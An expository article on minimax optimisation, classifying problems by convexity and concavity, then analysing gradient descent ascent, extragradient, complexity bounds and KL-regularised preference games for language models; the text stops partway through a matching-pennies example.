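# Classes of minimax problems by convexity, and why their analysis differs

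## The problem, the two players' curvature, and what counts as a solution

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem with two players and one function f. The minimising player chooses x and wants f(x, y) to be small. The maximising player chooses y and wants the same number to be large. In symbols the problem is

min_x max_y f(x, y),

with x ranging over a set X of permitted choices and y over a set Y. John von Neumann began the theory in 1928 with a paper on parlour games. The problem now turns up wherever a design has to hold up against the worst case, whether an opponent or a badly measured quantity is what makes the case bad.

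Sharing a cake is the household version. One child cuts, the other picks a piece. Let x be the left piece's share of the cake, and let y be the probability that the second child takes the left piece. On average the second child gets

f(x, y) = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y),

which the cutter wants to keep small. If the left piece is a quarter of the cake, the other child takes the right piece and gets three quarters. Cutting in half is the best the cutter can do.

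Machine learning has harder examples, such as adversarial training, in which an engineer trains a classifier to withstand deliberately altered inputs. Here x holds the weights of a neural network, y holds small changes to the training images, and f is the classifier's error on the changed images. The attacker picks the changes that maximize this error, within a limit on their size. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) lists this problem along with power allocation for radio transmitters that face a jammer, and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake samples and another classifies samples as real or fake.

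The cake problem can be solved with a line of algebra, while no known method guarantees finding the best weights in adversarial training. The number of variables is part of the difficulty, but the shape of f matters more, especially how it curves in each player's own variable.

### Curvature

Take a function g of one variable. It is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph:

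g((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b), for all a and b and every t between 0 and 1.

If g has a second derivative, it is convex exactly when g″ ≥ 0. A function g is concave if −g is convex, which means g″ ≤ 0 when the second derivative exists. A function whose graph is a straight line is both convex and concave.

Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, attributes the success of algorithms on convex functions to a local-to-global property, that every local minimum is also a global one. To see why, suppose a is a local minimum of a convex function g and b is any other point. For small t > 0, g(a) ≤ g((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b), which simplifies to g(a) ≤ g(b). A method that uses only slopes can therefore stop where the slope is zero.

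Strong convexity puts a number on the curvature. A function is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if g″ ≥ μ everywhere or, without second derivatives, if

g(b) ≥ g(a) + g′(a)(b − a) + (μ/2)(b − a)².

The graph then rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola. The function x² is strongly convex with μ = 2. The function x⁴ is convex but not strongly convex, because its second derivative, 12x², vanishes at zero. Strong concavity requires g″ ≤ −μ instead. A strongly convex function on the whole line has exactly one minimiser, but a merely convex one can have many, along a flat bottom, or none, like eˣ.

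In this field, a function g is smooth with constant L if its slope changes at a rate of at most L, meaning |g′(a) − g′(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b. For twice-differentiable functions, this is the same as |g″| ≤ L. The function |x| is not smooth, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

The condition number is the ratio κ = L/μ. It is never below 1, and it is large when curvature is much weaker in some places or directions than in others. The function h(a, b) = (100a² + b²)/2 has L = 100, μ = 1 and κ = 100. Gradient descent, which steps repeatedly against the gradient, can safely use a step size of 1/100 here. This removes the error in a in one step but shrinks the error in b by only one per cent per step, so halving the error in b takes about 69 steps.

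In a minimax problem, convexity in x means that f is convex as a function of x with y held fixed, and concavity in y is defined likewise with x held fixed. When x and y are vectors, each condition must hold along every line in that player's variable. The function f need not be convex in x and y jointly. For example, xy is linear in each variable, but it equals the convex function x² along x = y and the concave function −x² along x = −y. Smoothness is a joint condition, with L bounding how fast the whole gradient changes as x and y move together. Papers on nonconvex problems usually reserve μ for the maximising player's curvature, as *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) does. Where both players have curvature, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* (2020) uses a separate condition number for each.

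The phrase "nonconvex maximiser" regularly causes confusion because it means a player for whom f is not concave in y. "Nonconcave maximising player" is clearer. Maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative, so the maximising player has an easy, convex optimisation problem when f is *concave* in y. For example, (x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1, is convex in y, so the maximising player's problem is not convex. At x = 0.4, y = 0 gives 0.16 and y = 1 gives 0.36. Both are local maxima, and a player at y = 0 cannot tell from the slope there that y = 1 is better.

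### The grid of classes

Crossing the minimising player's three possibilities with the maximising player's gives nine classes, each with a problem to illustrate it.

| | f strongly concave in y | f concave in y | f nonconcave in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f strongly convex in x** | quadratic games such as ½x² + xy − ½y²; regularised preference games | support vector machine with its loss written as a maximum | (x − y)² on the unit square |
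| **f convex in x** | least squares written as a maximum | matrix games; xy; the cake | 0.2xy − cos y |
| **f nonconvex in x** | training against perturbations that carry a penalty for size | minimising the worst group's loss | sin(x + y); adversarial training; generative adversarial networks |

In a preference game, each player tries to produce answers that a judge prefers to the other's, and regularisation adds a penalty that curves f in both players' variables. Two other entries become minimax problems when their loss is rewritten as a maximum over y. Least squares minimises ½(ax − b)² over x, and this square equals the maximum over y of y(ax − b) − ½y², which is linear in x and strongly concave in y. A support vector machine is a classifier trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s) on each example, where s is linear in the weights x and is large when the example is correctly classified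 by a wide margin. The hinge loss equals the maximum of y(1 − s) over y between 0 and 1, so f is linear in y, and the usual penalty on the squared size of x makes f strongly convex in x.

The same device explains why concavity in y is common even when the problem is nonconvex in x, as it is when x holds the parameters of a neural network. The largest of several losses f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) equals the maximum of y₁f₁(x) + … + yₙfₙ(x) over nonnegative weights y that sum to 1. This sum is linear in y, and therefore concave, whatever the losses are. *Efficient Algorithms for Smooth Minimax Optimization* (2019) treats minimizing the largest of several losses as a separate class of problems.

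"Nonconvex" in the grid means only "not assumed convex". Each class therefore contains the classes above it and to its left, and a method that works for every problem in a class also works for those classes. The bottom row also contains ordinary nonconvex minimisation, because f need not depend on y. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, use this observation to rule out a general, efficient method for finding global solutions when f is nonconvex in x.

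The four classes in the upper left corner of the grid are symmetric about its diagonal. Replacing f by −f and swapping the players turns a strongly convex–concave problem into a convex–strongly concave one. In the other classes, this swap also reverses the order of play, so choosing x against the worst y becomes choosing y against the worst x, which can have a different answer.

### Solutions

The value function is what the minimising player suffers against a perfect opponent:

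Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y).

A best response y*(x) is a choice of y that attains this maximum. For the cake, Φ(x) is the larger of x and 1 − x, a V with its lowest point at one half. Taken literally, the minimax problem is to minimize Φ. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) calls a minimizer x of Φ, paired with a best response y*(x), a global minimax point. Such a point exists whenever f is continuous and both sets are compact (closed and bounded).

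A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, asks for more. It is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x in X and y in Y,

so that neither player gains by moving alone. The definition makes no reference to who moved first. For the cake the saddle point is an even cut and a coin toss.

Moving second never hurts. For any particular x′ and y′,

min_x f(x, y′) ≤ f(x′, y′) ≤ max_y f(x′, y).

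The left end does not involve x′ and the right end does not involve y′, so taking the y′ that makes the left end largest and the x′ that makes the right end smallest gives

max_y min_x f(x, y) ≤ min_x max_y f(x, y).

This inequality, called weak duality, holds without any convexity assumption. Equality can fail, but the theorem of von Neumann and Sion guarantees it when X and Y are convex sets (each contains the segment between any two of its points), at least one is compact, and f is continuous, convex in x and concave in y.

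Accounts of von Neumann's result differ slightly. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, describes it as a theorem about bilinear functions (linear in each variable) on simplices (sets of probability vectors). Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, credit the 1928 paper with covering continuous functions that are quasiconvex in one variable and quasiconcave in the other, also on simplices. Quasiconvexity is weaker than convexity and requires only that, for each number c, the points where the function is at most c form a convex set. Sion kept this weaker condition, allowed general convex sets, relaxed continuity to semicontinuity, and showed in a corollary that only one of the two sets needs to be compact.

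The compactness assumption cannot simply be dropped. Let f(x, y) = x + y, with both players free to choose any real number. The function is linear in each variable, but its value is plus infinity if the maximizing player moves second and minus infinity if the minimizing player does. Semicontinuity also matters. Sion gives a quasiconvex–quasiconcave function on the unit square that has a jump, and its values under the two orders of play are 0 and 1.

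When both sets are compact and the min-max equals the max-min, a saddle point exists. Let x* attain the min-max and y* the max-min. Then f(x*, y*) ≤ max_y f(x*, y) = min_x f(x, y*) ≤ f(x*, y*), so all of these are equal and (x*, y*) is a saddle point by definition. Without concavity in y, the middle equality can fail. For example, (x − y)² on the unit square has a max-min of 0 and a min-max of ¼.

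Outside the convex–concave classes a saddle point may not exist, and finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general. Researchers settle for conditions on slopes, and two such conditions are in use. Write ∂f/∂x for the vector of slopes in the coordinates of x, and ∂f/∂y likewise. A pair (x, y) is game-stationary if

∂f/∂x · (x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ in X, and ∂f/∂y · (y′ − y) ≤ 0 for every y′ in Y.

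At a game-stationary point, neither player can improve to first order by moving alone within the permitted set. If the point is in the interior of both sets, both players' gradients are zero. In a convex–concave problem, this local condition implies that each player's choice is globally optimal given the other's, so every game-stationary point is a saddle point. In general, the condition is weak. For example, x = 0 is stationary for −x², but it is the worst choice for the minimising player.

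The other condition, which many papers call "optimization stationarity", involves only x. It requires x to be a stationary point of the value function Φ, meaning that Φ has zero gradient there. Where Φ has kinks, as it does at one half in the cake example, the condition instead uses a smoothed version of Φ called the Moreau envelope.

Razaviyayn and colleagues point out that game-stationarity is easy to check at a given point but does not reflect the order of play. Stationarity of Φ reflects the order, but checking it can be intractable, since computing Φ means solving the maximising player's problem. A point can also satisfy one condition and not the other. With x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, the function 0.2xy − cos y has a global minimax point at (0, π), where its slope in x is 0.2π, so the point is not game-stationary. According to *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax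 Optimization* (2022), the relationships among such concepts in the nonconvex–nonconcave setting were still poorly understood. The concepts can coincide when f is smooth and concave in y, though the computation needed to satisfy each to within a given tolerance may still differ.

The accuracy ε is the tolerance allowed in a solution. Bernasconi and colleagues, for instance, replace the zeros in the game-stationary conditions with ε and −ε. Other papers measure the distance from stationarity differently, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a point with a small value on one measure may not have a small value on another. Two papers that both report the computation needed "to reach ε" may therefore be using different measures.

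### Gradient descent ascent, and how to count its cost

The simplest method lets each player follow its own slope. From the current pair (xₜ, yₜ), gradient descent ascent computes

xₜ₊₁ = P_X(xₜ − α·∂f/∂x), yₜ₊₁ = P_Y(yₜ + β·∂f/∂y),

with both slopes taken at (xₜ, yₜ). Here α and β are step sizes, and P_X and P_Y move a point that has left its permitted set to the nearest point inside. Some versions alternate, so that y responds to the new x. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, make α much smaller than β, so that x moves slowly while y adapts. A pair that the update leaves in place is exactly a game-stationary point. Whether the method ever arrives at one is a separate matter.

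Theorists measure a method's efficiency by how many gradient queries it makes, where each query evaluates f and its gradient at a point the method chooses. In the black-box model that Bubeck describes, a method is given the permitted sets but gets information about the function only through queries, and computation between queries is not counted. An upper bound is a number of queries within which a particular method reaches accuracy ε on every function in the class. A lower bound is a number such that every method needs at least that many queries on some function in the class, because fewer do not yield enough information.

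Lower bounds apply only under certain conditions. Those in *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021) cover "zero-respecting" methods, which include most standard gradient methods. These start at zero and keep each coordinate at zero until some gradient has had a nonzero entry there. The number of variables in the proof's hard functions grows like 1/ε², so the result concerns high-dimensional problems. Bubeck concedes that in many applications the formula for f is known, so a method that exploits it can beat a lower bound on queries.

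The counting is simplest for plain minimisation. Let h be smooth with constant L, but not necessarily convex. Each gradient step of size 1/L lowers h by at least |∇h|²/(2L), which is more than ε²/(2L) while the gradient is longer than ε. If h starts at most Δ above its lowest value, the method therefore takes fewer than 2LΔ/ε² steps to reach a gradient no longer than ε. With L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 20,000 steps. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order, LΔ/ε², so no first-order method can improve on this worst-case bound for this class by more than a constant factor.

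The argument for minimisation relies on a quantity that falls at every step. In a minimax problem, the minimising player's step lowers f and the maximising player's step raises it again, and the cake example shows that in general no other function of x and y falls at every improving move. The left piece is initially one quarter of the cake and y = ¼, so the second child expects 5/8 of the cake. The cutter enlarges the left piece to three quarters, which lowers the expectation to 3/8. The second child then raises y to ¾, which brings it back to 5/8. The cutter returns the left piece to one quarter, lowering the expectation to 3/8, and the second child returns y to ¼, raising it to 5/8. Each move gains the mover a quarter of the cake, but after four moves both players are back where they began. A function that fell at every improving move would have to fall four times and still return to its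 starting value, which is impossible.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, draw the same contrast for long paths of improving moves. If both players minimise, the value of f at a point shows how far along the path that point is. If one of them maximises, the same few values can recur on every stretch of the path, so they show almost nothing about position. They give this difference as a central reason why they could prove hardness for minimax problems but not for minimisation.

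Jin and colleagues note a related defect, that the steps of gradient descent ascent need not follow the gradient of any single function. For xy the direction of movement is (−y, x). If this were the negative gradient of some function h, h would have slope y in x and −x in y. Differentiating each slope in the other variable gives 1 and −1, but for a gradient the two would be equal. Convergence proofs therefore have to find some other quantity that decreases along the steps, such as the distance to a saddle point, where one exists, or the value function Φ. Zhang and colleagues combine a regularised value function with a measure of how far the current pair lags behind a moving saddle point.

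## Strongly convex–strongly concave problems: quadratic games and regularised preference games

When f has strong curvature in both variables, a proof can measure progress by showing that the distance to the saddle point falls at every step. We can show this by hand for a game where each player chooses one number.

### A quadratic game

Let x and y be any real numbers, and let

f(x, y) = (μ/2)x² + bxy − (μ/2)y², with μ and b positive.

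The second derivative is μ in x and −μ in y, so both players have curvature μ. The term bxy couples them, so when one player moves, the other's slope changes by b times the move. The slopes are ∂f/∂x = μx + by and ∂f/∂y = bx − μy. They are both zero only at (0, 0), the saddle point. The smoothness constant is L = √(μ² + b²), so κ² = 1 + b²/μ².

With the same step size η for both players, gradient descent ascent gives

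xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)xₜ − ηb·yₜ, yₜ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)yₜ + ηb·xₜ.

Squaring both and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = [(1 − ημ)² + η²b²]·(xₜ² + yₜ²).

The curvature pulls the pair towards the origin, which gives the term (1 − ημ)². The coupling moves the pair at right angles to the line to the origin, which increases its distance from the origin and adds η²b². For small η the pull outweighs the coupling, because its effect is of order η and the coupling's is of order η². The bracket equals 1 − 2ημ + η²L², which is lowest at η = μ/L², where it is 1 − 1/κ².

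When μ = 1 and b = 10, L² = 101. The best step size is η = 1/101, and each step then multiplies the squared distance by 100/101. Reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 means reducing its square by a factor of 1,000,000, which takes 1,389 steps. The distance grows when η is above 2/101. At η = 1/L, which is safe in plain minimisation, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.8.

The extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, changes only the place where the players read their slopes. They first take a trial step,

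x̃ = x − η·∂f/∂x(x, y), ỹ = y + η·∂f/∂y(x, y),

then return to (x, y) and take the real step with the slopes found at the trial point:

x_new = x − η·∂f/∂x(x̃, ỹ), y_new = y + η·∂f/∂y(x̃, ỹ).

At the starting point (1, 0), the slopes in x and y are 1 and 10, so with η = 0.05 the trial point is (0.95, 0.5). The slopes at the trial point are 5.95 and 9, so the real step from (1, 0) leads to (0.7025, 0.45). This reduces the squared distance to the solution from 1 to about 0.70. Gradient descent ascent would have stopped at the trial point, where the squared distance is 1.15. The difference comes mostly from the slope in x, which is nearly six times as steep at the trial point because it includes the effect of the maximising player's move.

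The factor of 0.70 is the same from every starting point in this game. Reducing the distance a thousandfold takes 39 steps with two gradient queries each, for a total of 78 queries instead of 1,389. A step size of η = 0.08 is better than 0.05, since it gives a factor of 0.53 and needs only 22 steps.

These figures flatter extragradient. Raise b to 1,000 and lower η to 0.0005, and the factor is still 0.81, so 67 steps suffice even though κ is now about a hundred times larger. Gradient descent ascent would need some 13.8 million. On this game extragradient draws most of its progress from the coupling, and hardly any from the curvature. To see what happens when the coupling is not there to help, add a second pair of variables:

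f = ½x₁² + 1000x₁y₁ − ½y₁² + ½x₂² − ½y₂².

The first pair diverges unless the step size is below roughly 1/1000. Only its own weak curvature moves the second pair toward the solution. At η = 0.0005, its distance from the solution shrinks by 0.05 per cent per step, so reducing that distance a thousandfold takes about 13,800 steps.

*A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2019) describes the two mechanisms in general. Extragradient converges through one when coupling dominates and through the other when curvature dominates. In between, it benefits from whichever is more favourable. The worst case combines the two. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (Lee, Cho and Yun, 2024) constructs a function with three variables per player on which extragradient needs a number of steps proportional to the condition numbers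 for any choice of constant step sizes.

### Why the distance falls in general

Nothing in the argument depends on f being quadratic. Write z for the pair (x, y) and F(z) for the vector (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), so that gradient descent ascent moves from z to z − ηF(z). Let μx and μy be the two players' curvature constants. Take two pairs z and z′ and write down the inequality that defines strong convexity twice, once from x to x′ with y fixed and once from x′ to x with y′ fixed. Do the same for strong concavity in y, then combine the four. Every value of f cancels, and what remains is

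(F(z′) − F(z))·(z′ − z) ≥ μx|x′ − x|² + μy|y′ − y|².

Mathematicians call this property strong monotonicity. In one dimension it just means that F increases at no less than a certain rate.

The solution is therefore unique. Without constraints, F is zero at every saddle point, so the left side is zero for any two saddle points. The right side is positive unless the points coincide, so they must coincide. With constraints, the game-stationary conditions at the two points make the left side at most zero, and the same conclusion follows.

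It also follows that the distance falls. Let z* be the solution, let there be no constraints, and let μ be the smaller of the two curvature constants. Then

|z − ηF(z) − z*|² = |z − z*|² − 2η·F(z)·(z − z*) + η²|F(z)|² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)·|z − z*|².

Strong monotonicity bounds the middle term and smoothness bounds the last. Together they give the same bracket as the quadratic game, because both inequalities are equalities in that game. So, when both players use the same constant step size, 1 − 1/κ² is the best guaranteed factor for gradient descent ascent based on κ alone. Plain gradient descent does much better on a strongly convex function, with a factor of roughly 1 − 1/κ for the distance, because the gradient of a single function lacks the steady sideways push that coupling produces.

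Both curvature constants matter. If one is zero, the middle term may vanish when only the corresponding player is away from the solution, while the term that increases the distance remains.

### The best possible cost

Let κx = L/μx and κy = L/μy be the two players' condition numbers. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Every complexity in it grows like log(1/ε) or a low power of log(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy takes little extra computation.

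| | Order of gradient queries | With κx = 100 and κy = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent | κxκy | 1,000,000 |
| Extragradient; optimistic gradient descent ascent | the larger of κx and κy | 10,000 |
| Accelerated methods | √(κxκy) | 1,000 |
| Lower bound for first-order methods | √(κxκy) | 1,000 |

Optimistic gradient descent ascent avoids the trial step by using the previous step's gradient to predict the next gradient. It moves by −2ηF(zₜ) + ηF(zₜ₋₁), so it needs one new query per step.

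Lee and colleagues separate the coupling between the players from each player's own curvature. Lxy bounds how fast one player's gradient changes when the other moves, and κxy = Lxy/√(μxμy). They compute κx and κy from each player's own smoothness. They prove a tight bound for gradient descent ascent, whose iteration count grows in proportion to κx + κy + κxy². For extragradient, the last term is κxy instead of κxy². The slowdown of gradient descent ascent therefore comes from the coupling, as in the quadratic game, where κx = κy = 1 and κxy = 10.

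They also prove that alternating gradient descent ascent is faster than simultaneous gradient descent ascent. They tested the methods on random quadratic games with 100 variables per player. In the hardest configuration, with κx = κy = 100 and κxy = 200, simultaneous steps took about 417,000 gradient computations on average, alternating steps took 777, and extragradient took 348. In the mildest, alternating steps took 106 and extragradient took 134. Their own method computes gradients at points slightly beyond the current ones and matches extragradient's order with half the computation per step. It took 135 gradient computations in the hardest configuration and 63 in the mildest.

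None of these methods reaches √(κxκy) in general. In plain convex minimisation, momentum reduces the number of iterations from order κ to order √κ. Two teams showed in 2019 that no first-order method for minimax problems can beat the corresponding bound of √(κxκy)·log(1/ε) when the number of variables may grow. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* came within logarithmic factors of this bound in 2020. Kovalev and Gasnikov (2022), in *The First Optimal Algorithm for Smooth and Strongly-Convex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, removed those factors, matching the bound up to a constant.

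Their idea is to turn the game into a minimisation problem, where acceleration is well understood. They introduce a new variable u in place of x and define

P(u, y) = |u|²/(2μx) + (μy/2)|y|² + G(u, y),

where G(u, y) is the maximum over x of u·x − f̂(x, y), and f̂ is f with the guaranteed curvature of both players taken out. P is convex in u and y together. Minimising it over u alone leaves −min_x f(x, y), so minimising it over both solves the original game.

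In the quadratic game, f̂ is bxy. Then G is zero when u = by and infinite everywhere else, because x is unbounded. P therefore has no ordinary gradient, so an accelerated gradient method cannot be applied to it directly. Kovalev and Gasnikov instead apply one to the Moreau envelope of P, which is smooth and has the same minimiser. Computing each gradient of the envelope requires solving an auxiliary problem, which an inner loop does approximately, using a method related to extragradient. The allowed error scales with the length of the move, so the inner loop need not run to high precision.

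Nested loops are awkward to run because each inner loop needs a stopping rule. *Near-Optimal Single-Loop Predictor–Corrector Extragradient Method* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids them by adding a memory of past gradients to extragradient, only for the player with the weaker curvature. The method makes two new queries per step and has complexity √(κxκy)·log(2κxκy/ε), so a logarithm of the condition numbers still separates it from the lower bound. The proof tracks a weighted combination of the distance, the gradients, the memory term and the gap in f, because the distance alone may not decrease at every step.

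They tested it on ridge regression written as a game with 50 variables per player, fixing μx at 1 and weakening μy. These are the queries needed to cut the squared distance a millionfold:

| μx/μy | Gradient descent ascent | Extragradient | Kovalev and Gasnikov | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 49 | 93 | 47 |
| 100 | 639 | 1,289 | 752 | 213 |
| 10,000 | 62,835 | 125,683 | 11,987 | 1,381 |

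Gradient descent ascent has the worst guarantee of the four methods but still beats extragradient in every row. The guarantees are for the worst function in the class, and random regression problems are evidently not the worst case. Apart from that reversal, the order of the methods matches the theory when the curvatures are strongly unequal. The test family is narrow, though, since the coupling is bilinear in every problem, and each method was tuned separately for each instance.

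The accelerated rate may not require additions to gradient descent ascent. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, reach it using the ordinary algorithm with some negative step sizes.

### Preference games for language models

Developers commonly train a language model on human comparisons by fitting a score to each response and then raising the model's average score. Scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, which a group can have even when each member is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three judges, who rank three responses C > A > B, B > C > A and A > B > C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

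Munos and colleagues therefore replace the score with a game. A policy lists the probability that a model gives each possible response to a prompt. The minimising player chooses a policy x and the maximising player chooses a policy y. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response i to response j. The probability that the judge prefers the maximising player's response is then the sum of yᵢPᵢⱼxⱼ over all i and j. This sum is linear in each policy, so it has no curvature in either.

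The curvature comes from a penalty for moving away from a reference policy r, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty on other grounds: estimated preferences are more reliable near the responses that people have actually compared, and developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. With a penalty of weight λ the game is

f(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ yᵢPᵢⱼxⱼ + λ·KL(x, r) − λ·KL(y, r), where KL(p, r) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ).

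The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Its second derivative in pᵢ is 1/pᵢ, which is at least 1 because pᵢ is a probability, and its mixed second derivatives are zero. So for any judges' preferences, f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, with a constant of at least λ for both.

The equilibrium is therefore unique. Munos and colleagues prove this with the monotonicity inequality, in which the preference terms cancel, as the coupling b did in the quadratic game, and only the divergences remain. At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy, which gives response i a probability proportional to rᵢ·exp(wᵢ/λ), where wᵢ is response i's win rate against that policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and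 Palfrey introduced into economics in 1995 to model players who choose better options more often but not always.

One assumption from the general theory fails. There is no upper limit on 1/pᵢ, so f is not smooth near policies that almost rule out some response, and κ is infinite. Methods for this game work with logarithms of probabilities and measure distance by KL itself. In the Nash-MD algorithm of Munos and colleagues, each round blends the current policy with r and then raises the probability of the responses that do well against the blend. If Dₜ is the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after t rounds, they show that

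Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηλ)Dₜ + 2η².

The penalty produces the factor below 1, as μ did before. Because of the extra 2η², the bound stops improving if η is fixed. η therefore shrinks over time, and the error after T rounds is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)).

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) removes the extra term with a trial step. When the win rates are known exactly, the divergence falls by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(λ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With ten responses, λ = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, a thousandfold reduction takes about 1,450 steps. For a language model, n is the number of texts it could write, which is so large that the theorem gives no usable number of steps.

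In practice, we don't know the equilibrium in advance, so we can't measure the distance to it during training. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead measures the most by which any opponent's win rate, adjusted for the penalties, can exceed one half. This gap is zero only at the equilibrium, and we can calculate it for a short list of responses because the best opponent has an explicit formula.

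### From probabilities to weights

All of this curvature is in the probabilities, and a neural network does not store those. It computes them from its weights. The smallest example has two responses and one weight w, with

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

as the probability of the first response and a reference policy of one half each. However far w moves, the win rate stays between 0 and 1 and the penalty's divergence between 0 and log 2. But a concave function on the whole line that never falls below some fixed level must be constant. The maximising player's objective is not constant, so it cannot be concave in w, and for the same reason the minimising player's cannot be convex.

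Increasing λ does not fix this, because it scales up the divergence's negative curvature as well as its positive curvature. The second derivative of the divergence in w is p(1 − p)·[1 − w(2p − 1)], which is positive near w = 0 but negative once either response has a probability above about 82 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues can still prove convergence because they assume a separate parameter for each response, which makes every policy with positive probabilities available, and because their update does not simply follow the gradient with respect to those parameters. A network instead shares its weights among all prompts and responses, and they list this gap between the proof and practice as a limitation. A network's objective is still convex in its outputs, though not in its weights, and some methods can use this structure.

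In their simulations with exact win rates and one number per response, the error fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. The advantage over other methods was greatest at λ = 0.01, where the game has the least curvature. They then trained Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, using a second copy of Gemma trained on human comparisons as the judge. After training with extragradient, the model's responses beat those of the reference model 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Nash-MD and 72 per cent for magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), another method with a fast guarantee. In direct comparisons with MPO, the extragradient models won between 51 and 53 per cent of the time. MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD head to head, a mild inconsistency in the judge's preferences of the kind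 that motivates the game. Margins this small, on one model and one dataset, are weak evidence that the faster rate carries over to neural networks.

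## Convex–concave problems: matrix games and the function xy

Take the curvature out of the quadratic game, set b = 1, and only the coupling remains:

f(x, y) = xy.

This function is linear in each variable, so it only just counts as convex–concave. Its one saddle point is (0, 0).

Problems without curvature are common. Minimising g(x) subject to the linear constraints Ax = b is the same as solving the minimax problem with f(x, y) = g(x) + y·(Ax − b), because the maximum over y is infinite unless x satisfies the constraints. Here y enters linearly whatever g is. With g = 0 and the single constraint x = 0, f(x, y) = xy.

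The convergence proof for curved problems relied on strong monotonicity. Without curvature, all that remains of it is

(F(z′) − F(z))·(z′ − z) ≥ 0,

and for xy the left side is always exactly zero. The term that pulled the pair towards the solution has gone.

### Spiralling out and spiralling in

The slopes of xy are y in x and x in y. With μ = 0 and b = 1, the quadratic game's formula for the squared distance after a step of gradient descent ascent becomes

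xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

Every step takes the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by half a per cent per step and reaches about 145 times its original value after 1,000 steps.

Extragradient reads the slopes at the trial point (x − ηy, y + ηx), so its real step is

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)xₜ − ηyₜ, yₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)yₜ + ηxₜ.

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, so after 1,000 steps the distance is about 0.7 per cent of its initial value.

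At (x, y), gradient descent ascent moves in the direction (−y, x), perpendicular to the line from the origin. If the players moved continuously, they would circle the origin forever. Each discrete step instead follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends further from the origin. With η = 0.1, the pair goes round once every 63 steps and ends each turn 37 per cent further out. Extragradient moves in the direction (−y, x) − η(x, y), which adds a small pull towards the origin. *Exploring New Frontiers in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) gives this geometry as a reason to use extragradient when several organisations, each holding different features of the same records, train a model together.

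Shrinking the steps doesn't make gradient descent ascent converge. After T steps, the distance from the solution is the starting distance times a product of factors √(1 + ηₜ²), each at least 1. Alternating steps, which worked well with curvature, only stop the growth. When the y update uses the new x, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so the pair (x, y) stays on an ellipse.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, explain extragradient as an approximation to the proximal point method, in which both players use the slopes at the point where the step will end. For xy that method divides the squared distance by exactly 1 + η², the factor by which gradient descent ascent multiplies it. Since

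1/(1 + η²) = 1 − η² + η⁴ − η⁶ + …,

extragradient's factor matches the first three terms. The proximal point method usually has to solve a system of equations at each step, while extragradient needs only one more gradient.

### Matching pennies

In a matrix game, each player picks from a finite list and a table gives the payoff. Matching pennies is the smallest interesting example. Each player shows heads or tails, and the maximising player wins a coin from the other if the two match and loses a coin if they differ. Let x be the minimising player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and define y the same way for the maximising player. The maximising player's expected winnings are then xy, with both variables between −1 and 1. The cake game is equivalent to matching pennies, since its payoff in these coordinates is ½ + ½xy.

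The limits on x and y keep the pair bounded but don't make it converge. One example starts from (1, 1), where both players always show heads, with η = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Whenever a step leaves the square, projection moves the pair back to the edge.

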